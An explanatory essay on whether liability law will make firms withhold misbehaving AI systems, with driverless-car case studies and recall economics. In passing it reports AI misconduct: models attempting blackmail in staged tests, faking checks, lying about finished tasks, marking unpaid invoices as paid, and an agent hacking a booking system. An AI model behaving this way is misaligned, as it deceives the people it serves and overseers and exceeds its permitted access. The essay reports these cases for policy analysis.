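# Will liability stop firms from deploying AI systems that show early misbehavior?

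## The claim and the law it rests on

The claim is that a firm that sees its AI misbehave will hold it back, because releasing it would mean paying for the harm. This rests on a general idea about liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which victims enforce through lawsuits and settlements. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, states the idea in its usual form, that the threat of payment gives firms a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, the hopeful forecast is that problems will show in small ways first, and the firm's own lawyers and accountants will then make sure the system is held back.

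Optimists argue that liability makes it cheaper for firms to stop using a misaligned system than to keep it running, so they will catch and withdraw such systems early. Some critics respond that liability instead leads firms to delay action and hide problems. Others say the worst AI harms would exceed what any firm could pay, so the threat of damages would fail to deter them.

### Five conditions

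The claim sounds like a single step, but it needs five things to be true at once:

1. The firm looks for misbehavior and sees it.
2. The firm expects victims to trace the harm to its system.
3. The firm can pay what it would owe, so that a bigger bill is really worse for it than a smaller one.
4. Stopping costs less than the payment the firm expects.
5. The people who know about the misbehavior reach the people who decide about release.

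Stopping here means anything from postponing a launch to recalling a product or withdrawing it from the market for safety reasons. A firm that can fix a system cheaply will usually do so and keep selling it. If the fix works, optimists about liability can count that as a success.

Tracing, ability to pay and the cost of stopping fit into one inequality. Let S be the profit a firm gives up by stopping, h the chance that the released system does serious harm, t the chance that victims trace the harm and collect, D the damages and A the firm's assets. Liability alone makes stopping the cheaper choice when

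S < h × t × min(D, A)

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the damages and the assets. Take an invented coding agent that earns $300 million. Tests suggest a 5 percent chance of a $4 billion accident, and victims have an even chance of collecting. The expected payment is $100 million, so the firm keeps selling. At a 20 percent chance of the accident the expected payment is $400 million, and stopping is cheaper. If the firm has only $1 billion to lose, the figure drops back to $100 million and the agent stays on sale.

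The other two conditions act through h, the chance of harm as the decision-makers estimate it. That estimate stays low if nobody ran the test or if the result never left the engineering team.

Harm is harder to trace to its source with software than with a burst tire, because more parties may be involved. The developer trains the model, and a deployer, often a different firm, uses it in a product or business. A cloud company may host it, and a user gives it the task. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a case in which a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, and she may never learn that AI was involved. Delay also weakens deterrence, since years can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and a firm gives less weight to money due in eight years than to this quarter's revenue.

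### What counts as early misbehavior

Early misbehavior means signs, in testing or early use, that an AI system acts against what its developer or users intend, before it has done large harm. These signs often come from tests. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists staged experiments in which models attempted blackmail, and developers' own reports of models that faked checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. Researchers still dispute what the staged experiments mean, so a firm has some room to discount them in good faith.

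The sign can also be a small incident. Axios reports that when a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Some small incidents are near misses, meaning that the harm could plausibly have been far worse. The fitness class incident was probably not a near miss, though the same behavior on a hospital's booking system would be. Sometimes the sign is only a complaint, such as a customer's e-mail about a bookkeeping agent that marked invoices as paid when it had not paid them.

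Most of the well-known lawsuits against AI companies are about chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, delusions or violence, not about misaligned agents. By June 2026, more than twenty suits were pending against OpenAI alone (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). These cases matter here mainly because judges are using them to work out rules that would also apply to misaligned agents.

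### The legal concepts

Most of those rules belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them. In the United States, judges have made most of tort law case by case, and each state has its own version. Tort law applies to AI developers without any new statute.

Under negligence law, a firm pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money, the model hacks into bank accounts, and the developer may owe damages if it skipped reasonable precautions against that kind of malfunction. To decide what was reasonable, courts consider expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. They also ask whether the firm could have foreseen the harm, and early misbehavior is directly relevant to that question. A developer might argue that the exact chain of events was too novel to predict,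 but it would have trouble doing so if its own test report described the same behavior. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Journal of Tort Law, argues that accepting this defense would put responsibility in the wrong place.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it caused, whether or not it was careful. A company that stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage from an explosion even if it followed every safety rule.

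Sellers of products face a further set of rules, some strict and some closer to negligence. A product has a design defect when the design itself is unsafe, not just one badly made copy. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* uses the example of an AI system that reads MRI scans. If the system kept learning after the sale and got better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others, a patient with a missed tumor could blame the design. A separate claim, failure to warn, would apply if the system were unreliable on low-resolution scans and the maker had not told the hospital.

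Duties can continue after the sale. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's supreme court described a duty of care that can require a warning, a stronger warning, or taking the product off the market. A drug company breaches it by continuing to sell a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Of these rules, this one comes closest to what the optimists need, because it exposes a company to liability for continuing to sell.

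Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. They depend on what the firm knew. The usual test is reckless indifference to other people's rights, or conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk; ordinary carelessness is not enough. If a developer's agent drains accounts, the developer may owe the victims their losses even if it saw no earlier sign of the problem. It may owe a good deal more, in punitive damages, if it saw the agent do this in testing and released it anyway.

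Plaintiffs use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, to find out what a firm knew. Juries can end up seeing test reports and engineers' chat messages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested thoroughly, and its records are the obvious place to check. Judges can also order disclosure very early in a case. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a judge in San Francisco told OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her.

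Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in a settlement rather than a verdict. In a confidential settlement, the victim accepts payment and agrees not to disclose the terms, and sometimes the evidence. If a hospital settles this way with a patient over a misread scan, the next patient won't hear about it.

### Which standard applies to AI makers

Negligence is the more likely standard in the United States. Ramakrishnan calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges consider the technology useful to society. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder to show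 while there is no settled standard of reasonable practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Negligence law has a gap that matters for early misbehavior. The duty of care covers injury to people and property, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and under present doctrine the customer has no negligence claim against anyone. The person bumped from the fitness class would also have no claim under the American rule. A firm may therefore owe no damages for the small incidents that are supposed to alert it, and Ramakrishnan wants judges to widen the duty partly for this reason.

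Courts have begun to treat chatbots as products, which would allow strict liability claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI. The judge applied product law to design choices, such as the lack of age checks, but not to the ideas and expressions in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as an extension of reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. Even without strict liability, companies can be held liable for how they design software. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

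The law here is still uncertain. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and four related ones. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI was still arguing in federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be a product. Plaintiffs hedge by combining claims, and National Law Review describes suits that plead strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and consumer-protection claims together. The European Union is going further, with a directive due in December 2026 that makes it easier to claim for defective commercial AI software. Even where product rules apply, they cover only things that a firm sells or distributes. They would miss damage done by a model that its developer is still using in-house, where much early misbehavior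 turns up, though negligence would cover it.

Scholars also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a system, and the optimists' case depends on the answer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, argues that in negligence cases courts consider only whether a firm took adequate precautions in what it chose to do. A developer that took every known precaution would then owe nothing for harm from behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. If Weil is right, negligence law gives firms a reason to take precautions but no reason to withhold a system.

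Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find some activities too risky to carry on, as in the Wyeth case. In a 1951 decision of Britain's House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by telling a jury that it had released a dangerous model because nothing could make it safer. He found no AI developer that had tried this defense; each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Existing cases support his position better than the opposing one, though they concern drugs, chemicals and cricket rather than AI.

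### Other reasons a firm might stop

Liability is only one of the pressures on a firm with a dangerous product, and in industries such as drugs and cars several act at once. Even if no victim wins compensation, regulators can set rules in advance, order recalls or impose fines, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and customers can leave.

A government lawsuit that seeks penalties for unlawful conduct is closer to regulation than to a claim for compensation, but the two are easily confused. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, the same week that private plaintiffs filed claims, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers both. Politicians also mix categories. The senators in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* want civil and criminal liability together.

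Reputation's effect is the hardest to separate from liability's, because lawsuits themselves produce bad publicity. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several empirical studies in which the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost. A firm that withdraws a product after being sued may therefore be reacting to bad publicity that might not have occurred without the lawsuit. A recall that follows a regulator's order is weak evidence about liability. A firm that shelves a system after one bad test, with no regulator asking and no customers yet to lose, would be much better evidence, though its managers may simply not have wanted to hurt anyone.

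## The case that firms will stop, and the record of driverless cars

Optimists argue that a company will not release an AI system if it expects to pay more for the harm than it earns. Suppose a company expects an AI system to earn it $20 million and do $50 million of harm to other people. If the company must pay for all of the harm, it would lose $30 million by releasing the system, so it stops. It would do so even if it cared only about profit and no regulator knew that the system existed.

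If victims can trace only 30 percent of the harm to the company, it pays $15 million, keeps $5 million and goes ahead. The victims bear the other $35 million. Liability would stop the company only if victims could trace more than 40 percent of the harm, because 40 percent of $50 million equals the $20 million profit it would give up. In the inequality from the previous section, S is $20 million, the expected harm h × D is $50 million, and t is 0.3.

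Courts can make up for victims who never sue by awarding more to those who win. If 30 percent of victims trace their losses to the company and win, each would have to collect about 3.3 times the loss (1 ÷ 0.3) to bring the company's total back to $50 million. Punitive damages could supply the difference, but juries base them on how badly a company behaved, not on how many victims failed to trace their losses to it.

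Optimists also have a reason to expect firms to stop early. A software fault is in every copy, so the expected damages grow with each new customer. If the firm carries on after seeing the fault, it also risks punitive damages. In this simple version, stopping is cheapest soon after the first bad test. In some economists' models, though, liability makes a firm delay a recall.

### The argument from ordinary business

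Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach much the same forecast without relying on lawsuits. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its effects will arrive over decades. They expect companies to keep AI under human control because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They also want regulation to reinforce this, and they count liability as a form of regulation, along with inspections and safety labels.

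"AI as Normal Technology" responds to the worry about misaligned AI by arguing that organizations extend trust in steps. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down at once. On this view, nobody would give such a system control of anything important, because it would already have failed at simpler tasks.

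The errand also shows where market pressure is too weak without the law. A robot that steals paperclips harms the store, while the robot's owner gets the paperclips sooner. The owner would probably still shut it down, but mainly because the store or the police could trace the theft to him. Customers have less reason to complain about an error when it harms a stranger instead of them, as in the fitness class incident.

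Some of the failures that Narayanan and Kapoor describe got past the early stages. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney," behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to have them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such cases help explain why adoption in risky fields is slow. That may be right, but hospitals were already using the sepsis tool on patients, for whom a missed case could be fatal.

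Narayanan and Kapoor grant several exceptions. Companies may race each other when they can leave the cost of poor safety to workers and customers, as steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once did. They think such races end once regulation makes companies bear that cost. A very large company might also do widespread damage that its eventual bankruptcy would do little to make up for, for example if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and caused data loss everywhere. They also mention an agent that escapes from an obscure deployer and copies itself, though they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They treat AI that behaves well only during testing as an engineering problem, which critics dispute.

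Social media is the exception that matters most for liability. Researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms they are blamed for, so companies have had little reason to change them. When a driverless car crashes, it is usually clear whose vehicle was involved, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An office agent that falsifies records seems closer to social media, since the damage may surface months later in another firm's accounts.

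Their main evidence that the market rewards safety comes from driverless cars. They compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber, find that the safer companies did better commercially, and think their safety records caused much of that success. Four companies is a small sample, and Waymo also had a head start and a rich parent company, Alphabet. Even so, if expected damages make firms stop anywhere, they should do so with driverless cars, which should suit liability better than almost any other use of AI. A crash has a time and a place, the car's sensors record it, and the injured person can usually identify the company.

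### Uber

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, e-mailed executives to warn that its test cars were hitting things far too often. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Five days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information, a technology news site, reported on the e-mail that December.

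The car's laser sensor reportedly detected Herzberg six seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the operator in the driver's seat was watching a television show on her phone. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) adds that an ordinary driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, because the road was so dark.

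Uber suspended its road tests in every city within about a day of the crash. Arizona's governor withdrew permission for its tests after eight days, and within eleven days Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum. The company therefore stopped before any court or regulator forced it to. Fear of damages may have played a part, but the test fleet had almost no revenue to lose, so even weak pressure would have been enough. Miller's e-mailed warning had not made Uber stop. It came only five days before the crash, which is a short time for a large company to act, but the people running the cars must have known about February's damage for weeks.

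Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. In December 2020 it handed the unit to Aurora, a smaller competitor, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Narayanan and Kapoor count safety as one factor in the failure. Money was clearly another, because the unit was expensive to run and the pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's ordinary business. The settlement with one family is unlikely to have mattered much compared with these financial pressures.

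### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, won operating permits from California's Public Utilities Commission on August 10, 2023. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire truck, seriously injuring the passenger. On August 26 another Cruise car struck a pedestrian at 1.4 miles per hour.

California's records did not show most of this. *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (Koopman, 2023) found that only eight of the 39 Cruise crashes in the federal database for July and August also appeared in the state's. The missing crashes included the one with the fire truck and six others with a known or possible injury. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Cruise may not have broken any rule. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required crash reports for cars in "testing" but not for cars in "deployment," and outsiders could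 not tell how Cruise decided which category applied.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise's public crash report did not mention the dragging. Koopman infers that it was described in a passage Cruise had blacked out as "confidential business information."

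The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. Koopman suspected at the time that another state was about to ban the cars anyway.

Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that more than a hundred employees, including senior leaders, had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff tried to show officials the video over a poor internet connection, but nobody described what it showed. Senior leaders therefore knew about the dragging and either withheld the information or failed to mention it. Cruise depended on its permits, so it had a reason to stay quiet regardless of any damages it might have to pay.

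The payments that followed totaled about $10 million to $14 million, which was small for a company of this size. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. The press reported that its settlement with the injured woman was between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, and it expected to save over $1 billion a year by doing so.

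General Motors said its reasons were the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of the permit was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Both explanations can be true, since a company that cannot run its cars for months keeps paying its engineers while a competitor gains customers. Either way, Cruise owed damages and penalties equal to about a thousandth of what General Motors had invested.

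### Tesla

Tesla differs from the other three because most of its cars need an attentive human driver, even with the driver-assistance software on. Tesla can therefore blame the driver for a crash, sometimes rightly. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found in 2026 that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

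The first well-known Autopilot death came in May 2016, when Joshua Brown's Model S drove into the side of a truck in Florida at 74 miles per hour. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe notes that the public learned of it only in late June, when Tesla published a blog post describing Autopilot as in a "public beta phase." He criticizes carmakers for keeping the lessons of such crashes to themselves and wants them to share the data. By early 2020, Marchant and Bazzi had counted at least four deaths of Tesla drivers who had relied on Autopilot.

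The largest verdict against Tesla over Autopilot concerns a crash in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

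Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have key records of the crash. According to the Washington Post, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered them from the car's computer, and Tesla later found a copy on its own servers. Tesla denied that it had hidden anything on purpose. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in a separate Florida case accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests. That is only an allegation, and the tests were not about Autopilot. If victims need the company's data to prove their case, tracing a harm to its cause is less certain than it first appears, even for car crashes.

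The Benavides case was still on appeal in July 2026. The judge had refused in February to set the verdict aside. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, July 2026). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law. The smaller request would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million. Under a three-to-one limit, a victim could collect four times the loss, so punitive damages could still make up for lawsuits that are never brought, as long as at least a quarter of victims sue and win.

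Tesla's revenue in 2025 was roughly $95 billion, so the full $243 million equals about one day of sales. The company has mostly kept other cases away from juries. In September 2026 it settled, on confidential terms, a suit over a Model S that had struck a parked fire engine in California, killing the driver and injuring his brother, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the family's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward. 凤凰网 (Ifeng, September 2026) describes settling this way as Tesla's usual practice, cites another settlement in June over a pedestrian's death, and puts the total of claims over its driving software at up to $14.5 billion, though plaintiffs rarely collect everything they claim. Some of the exposure has also shrunk because a federal appeals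 court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

A company can also respond to liability by seeking laws that limit it. A bill in Florida's senate would have limited when courts could allow punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can bring it back, and one of Tesla's lobbying firms in the state has begun working on this kind of liability.

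Regulators had more visible effects on the product. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In December 2025, California's DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars for 30 days because the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. Within about two months, Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and stopped offering Autopilot on new cars, though it kept selling its more ambitious package, Full Self-Driving. The Benavides verdict may have helped persuade Tesla that the name was a legal risk, but it did not lead Tesla to take its driving software off the road.

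### Waymo

Waymo has the best-documented safety record of the four and has also been the quickest to recall and pause. In February 2024 it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. A robotaxi fleet can carry out such a recall with a software update, which costs little and lets rides continue.

Waymo found it harder to fix how its cars handle freeway construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides because of the problem in May 2026. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones, and later that year it returned to freeways. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass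 highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and found that Waymo's earlier fixes had not stopped the cars from entering work zones. Waymo then halted freeway rides everywhere, not just in California. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

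Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Nobody could have sued for an injury, so the damages were zero. It was still a near miss, because a road crew might have been standing in the lane, and the DMV could act on it without waiting for someone to be hurt.

Waymo's decision to give up freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is better evidence for the optimists, because California's DMV has no power in those cities. Expected damages are a plausible reason for the decision. If a Waymo had killed a road worker in Phoenix the following week, the family's lawyers could have shown the jury a California finding of imminent hazard and asked for punitive damages. But Waymo also had to think about regulators in the other states, and about passengers who had seen the video of the officer swerving. The pause in May also supports the optimists, since Waymo seems to have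 begun it before filing the federal report. However, federal law requires manufacturers to report and repair safety defects, so the threat of lawsuits was not the only pressure on Waymo. Waymo then resumed the rides after making a fix that did not work.

Waymo's overall injury figures are very good. In its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo's data hub lists a 95 percent reduction, or 55 fewer, which implies about three instead of 58.

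Independent researchers broadly agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes, counting only those that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the same study found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco to slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

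These numbers are little help in judging safety on freeways, because Waymo's figures for human drivers come from surface streets. A fleet can also be much safer than human drivers on average and still have one recurring dangerous behavior. Nor can the numbers be used to compare companies. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, since no mileage was available for the others. Narayanan and Kapoor's link between safety and commercial success is therefore based on reputation and a few notorious crashes, and customers who wanted to choose the safest company would also be unable to compare crash rates.

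Waymo's record also shows a flaw in the deterrence calculation. A company is liable for the harm its product does but gets no credit for the harm it prevents. If Waymo has to pay for its 185 injury crashes, its bill rises with every mile it drives, even though about 840 other injury crashes never happen. Marchant and Bazzi expected this to slow the whole industry. They thought juries would be harsh on unfamiliar technology, and lawyers could argue in almost any crash that a better machine would have avoided it. They describe a motorcyclist who ran into a Cruise test car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled with him anyway.

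### Damages and permits

A permit works differently from a lawsuit because the company can lose its whole business over a fault in one part of it. Let q be the chance that a regulator shuts the company down over the fault, and V the value of everything the company would then lose. Stopping the faulty part is the cheaper choice when

S < h × t × min(D, A) + q × V

A robotaxi company that earns $20 million a year from freeway rides and expects to owe $2 million for accidents there would keep its cars on the freeway if liability were its only concern. If it also saw a 5 percent chance of losing permits worth $1 billion, its expected loss would rise by $50 million, and it would take the cars off the freeway.

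Cruise shows how large V can be compared with damages. It also shows that a company with that much at stake has a strong reason to keep bad news from the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the "ever-present threat of license revocation" with keeping driverless car companies in check. People who cite their explanation as evidence that liability alone was enough leave out this threat, which did more than liability to restrain the companies.

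Optimists could answer that when liability works well, a company never launches the dangerous version and no one outside hears about it, so visible halts are poor evidence of liability's effect. Marchant and Bazzi give this some support, describing worry about lawsuits as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. The General Motors settlement also suggests that companies take even weak claims seriously. But companies may launch cautiously for other reasons, including the permit rules, and worry about liability did not stop Uber from testing with its automatic braking off or Cruise from expanding after a month of injuries.

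The record of driverless cars supports the claim that firms stop when a regulator can revoke their permission to operate, or when a death makes continuing look hard to defend. It gives much weaker support to the claim that expected damages are enough to stop them. The difference matters for AI agents because most need no permit comparable to Waymo's. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files can turn the agent back on without approval from an agency like the DMV. Without such a regulator, q is close to zero, and the decision to stop depends on damages and on what customers and the press find out.

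## The case that liability delays recalls and discourages testing

Where no regulator can shut a company down, the amount it pays for a dangerous product depends largely on how many victims work out what harmed them. If the company stops selling the product and explains why, people who had blamed bad luck find out whom to sue. Critics of the optimists' forecast argue that this gives a company a reason to keep a dangerous product on sale and to avoid finding out how dangerous it is.

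### A recall as an invitation to sue

Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, turned the first half of this argument into a simple model. Omri Ben-Shahar, then a law professor at the University of Michigan, had in mind cases like the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker faced thousands of lawsuits soon after withdrawing it. In the model, a company has been selling a product that everyone believed to be safe. It then receives private evidence that the product may be harmful, and it must either recall the product or go on selling it. The choice depends on five quantities (V and q had other meanings in the formula for permits):

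- V is what the company earns from each further sale. Ben-Shahar assumes that this equals what the product is worth to the customer.
- H is the harm that each user suffers if the product is harmful, in dollars.
- q is the chance that the product is harmful.
- π is the chance that a harmed user can hold the company liable if it never recalls the product.
- α is the number of past sales for every future sale.

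Ben-Shahar also treats π as the share of the harm that the product really caused. The other victims would have had the same heart attack anyway, perhaps from high cholesterol. Each further sale therefore does qπH of expected harm, and a recall is worthwhile for society if

V < qπH

The company's own calculation is different. If it keeps selling, it earns V and expects to pay qπ(1 + α)H to past and future customers together. If it recalls the product, it owes nothing to future customers. But Ben-Shahar assumes that every past customer who suffered the harm now sues and wins, including those whose heart attack had another cause, so the company expects to pay qαH. It recalls only if

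V − qπ(1 + α)H < −qαH

which rearranges to

V < qH[π(1 + α) − α]

Suppose q is 0.5, π is 0.8 and H is $1,000. A recall is worthwhile for society if each further sale earns less than $400. A company with one past sale for every future sale recalls only if each further sale earns less than $300.

Suppose a product earns $350 a sale. If the company recalls it, the company gives up $350 and saves $400 in expected damages owed to the future customer. But the recall also adds $100 (0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000) in expected damages owed to the past customer, whose chance of collecting for a harmful product rises from 80 percent to 100 percent. The company is $50 better off leaving the product on sale.

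The distortion arises because customers and courts lack some of the company's information, so a recall increases what the company owes for harm that no recall can undo. If they had all the information, the company would owe past customers qπαH with or without a recall. The two amounts would cancel, and the company would recall whenever V < qπH, so strict liability would give it the right incentive. Ben-Shahar does not blame greed, because the company's revenue reflects something customers value and so belongs in society's calculation too.

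Negligence, the more likely standard for AI developers, gives companies a similar reason to delay recalls, because a court that learns of a recall is more likely to decide in hindsight that the company was careless to sell the product.

### Why waiting makes stopping harder

In the example, the company's threshold falls by $100 each time α rises by one. With two past sales for every future sale, the company recalls only if it earns less than $200 a sale. With four, the threshold is zero, so it keeps selling as long as it earns anything. With five, it would accept a loss of up to $100 on each sale to avoid the announcement.

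Optimists expect growing liability exposure to push a company toward stopping. California's supreme court reasoned similarly in *Ault v. International Harvester*, a 1974 case about a vehicle defect. In 1983 the legal scholar James Henderson suspected the opposite, that makers of products long on the market would avoid safety improvements because these could help people suing over the older designs. Ben-Shahar sides with Henderson, provided that a recall leads to more successful claims. Both sides agree that stopping costs a company least soon after the first bad sign, but they disagree about whether growing exposure makes a company that has waited longer more likely to stop.

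AI developers could reach a high α quickly because they replace their models often. If a model has been in steady use for ten months and its developer plans to retire it in two more months, α is five. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the developer would keep the model running until its planned retirement and say nothing about the danger.

### Why the company tests too little

A company has little reason to pay for a test if it would not act on a bad result. Suppose the product in the example earns $500 a sale, so that without further evidence both the company and society would keep it on the market. A conclusive test would be worth $150 per future sale to society, because half the time it would reveal that the product does $800 of harm for $500 of benefit. With one past sale for every future sale, the company would gain only $50 per future sale from the test, since acting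 on a bad result would bring more lawsuits. With two past sales for every future sale, the test would be worth nothing to the company, because it would keep selling even if it knew for certain that the product was harmful.

Too little testing also makes the delay worse. If the company is the main source of information about its product, testing too little means it discovers the danger later, when it has more past customers to worry about.

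Forcing companies to publish what they find can reduce testing further. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares companies that must disclose their test results with companies that may keep them private. A company that may keep its results private has more reason to test, because it can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. Its silence makes customers suspicious, but hurts it less than disclosing a bad result would, because customers can't tell whether it hid a bad result or never ran a test.

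Suppose a company's product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $100 million if it shows that the product is safe and $50 million if customers learn that it is dangerous. When disclosure is voluntary, a silent company earns, say, $65 million. Testing raises its expected earnings to $82.5 million, because it can disclose a good result and hide a bad one. When disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a silent company never tested, so they are less suspicious and it earns, say, $70 million. Testing raises its expected earnings to only $75 million, because it must disclose a bad result. A $10 million test therefore pays for itself under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one.

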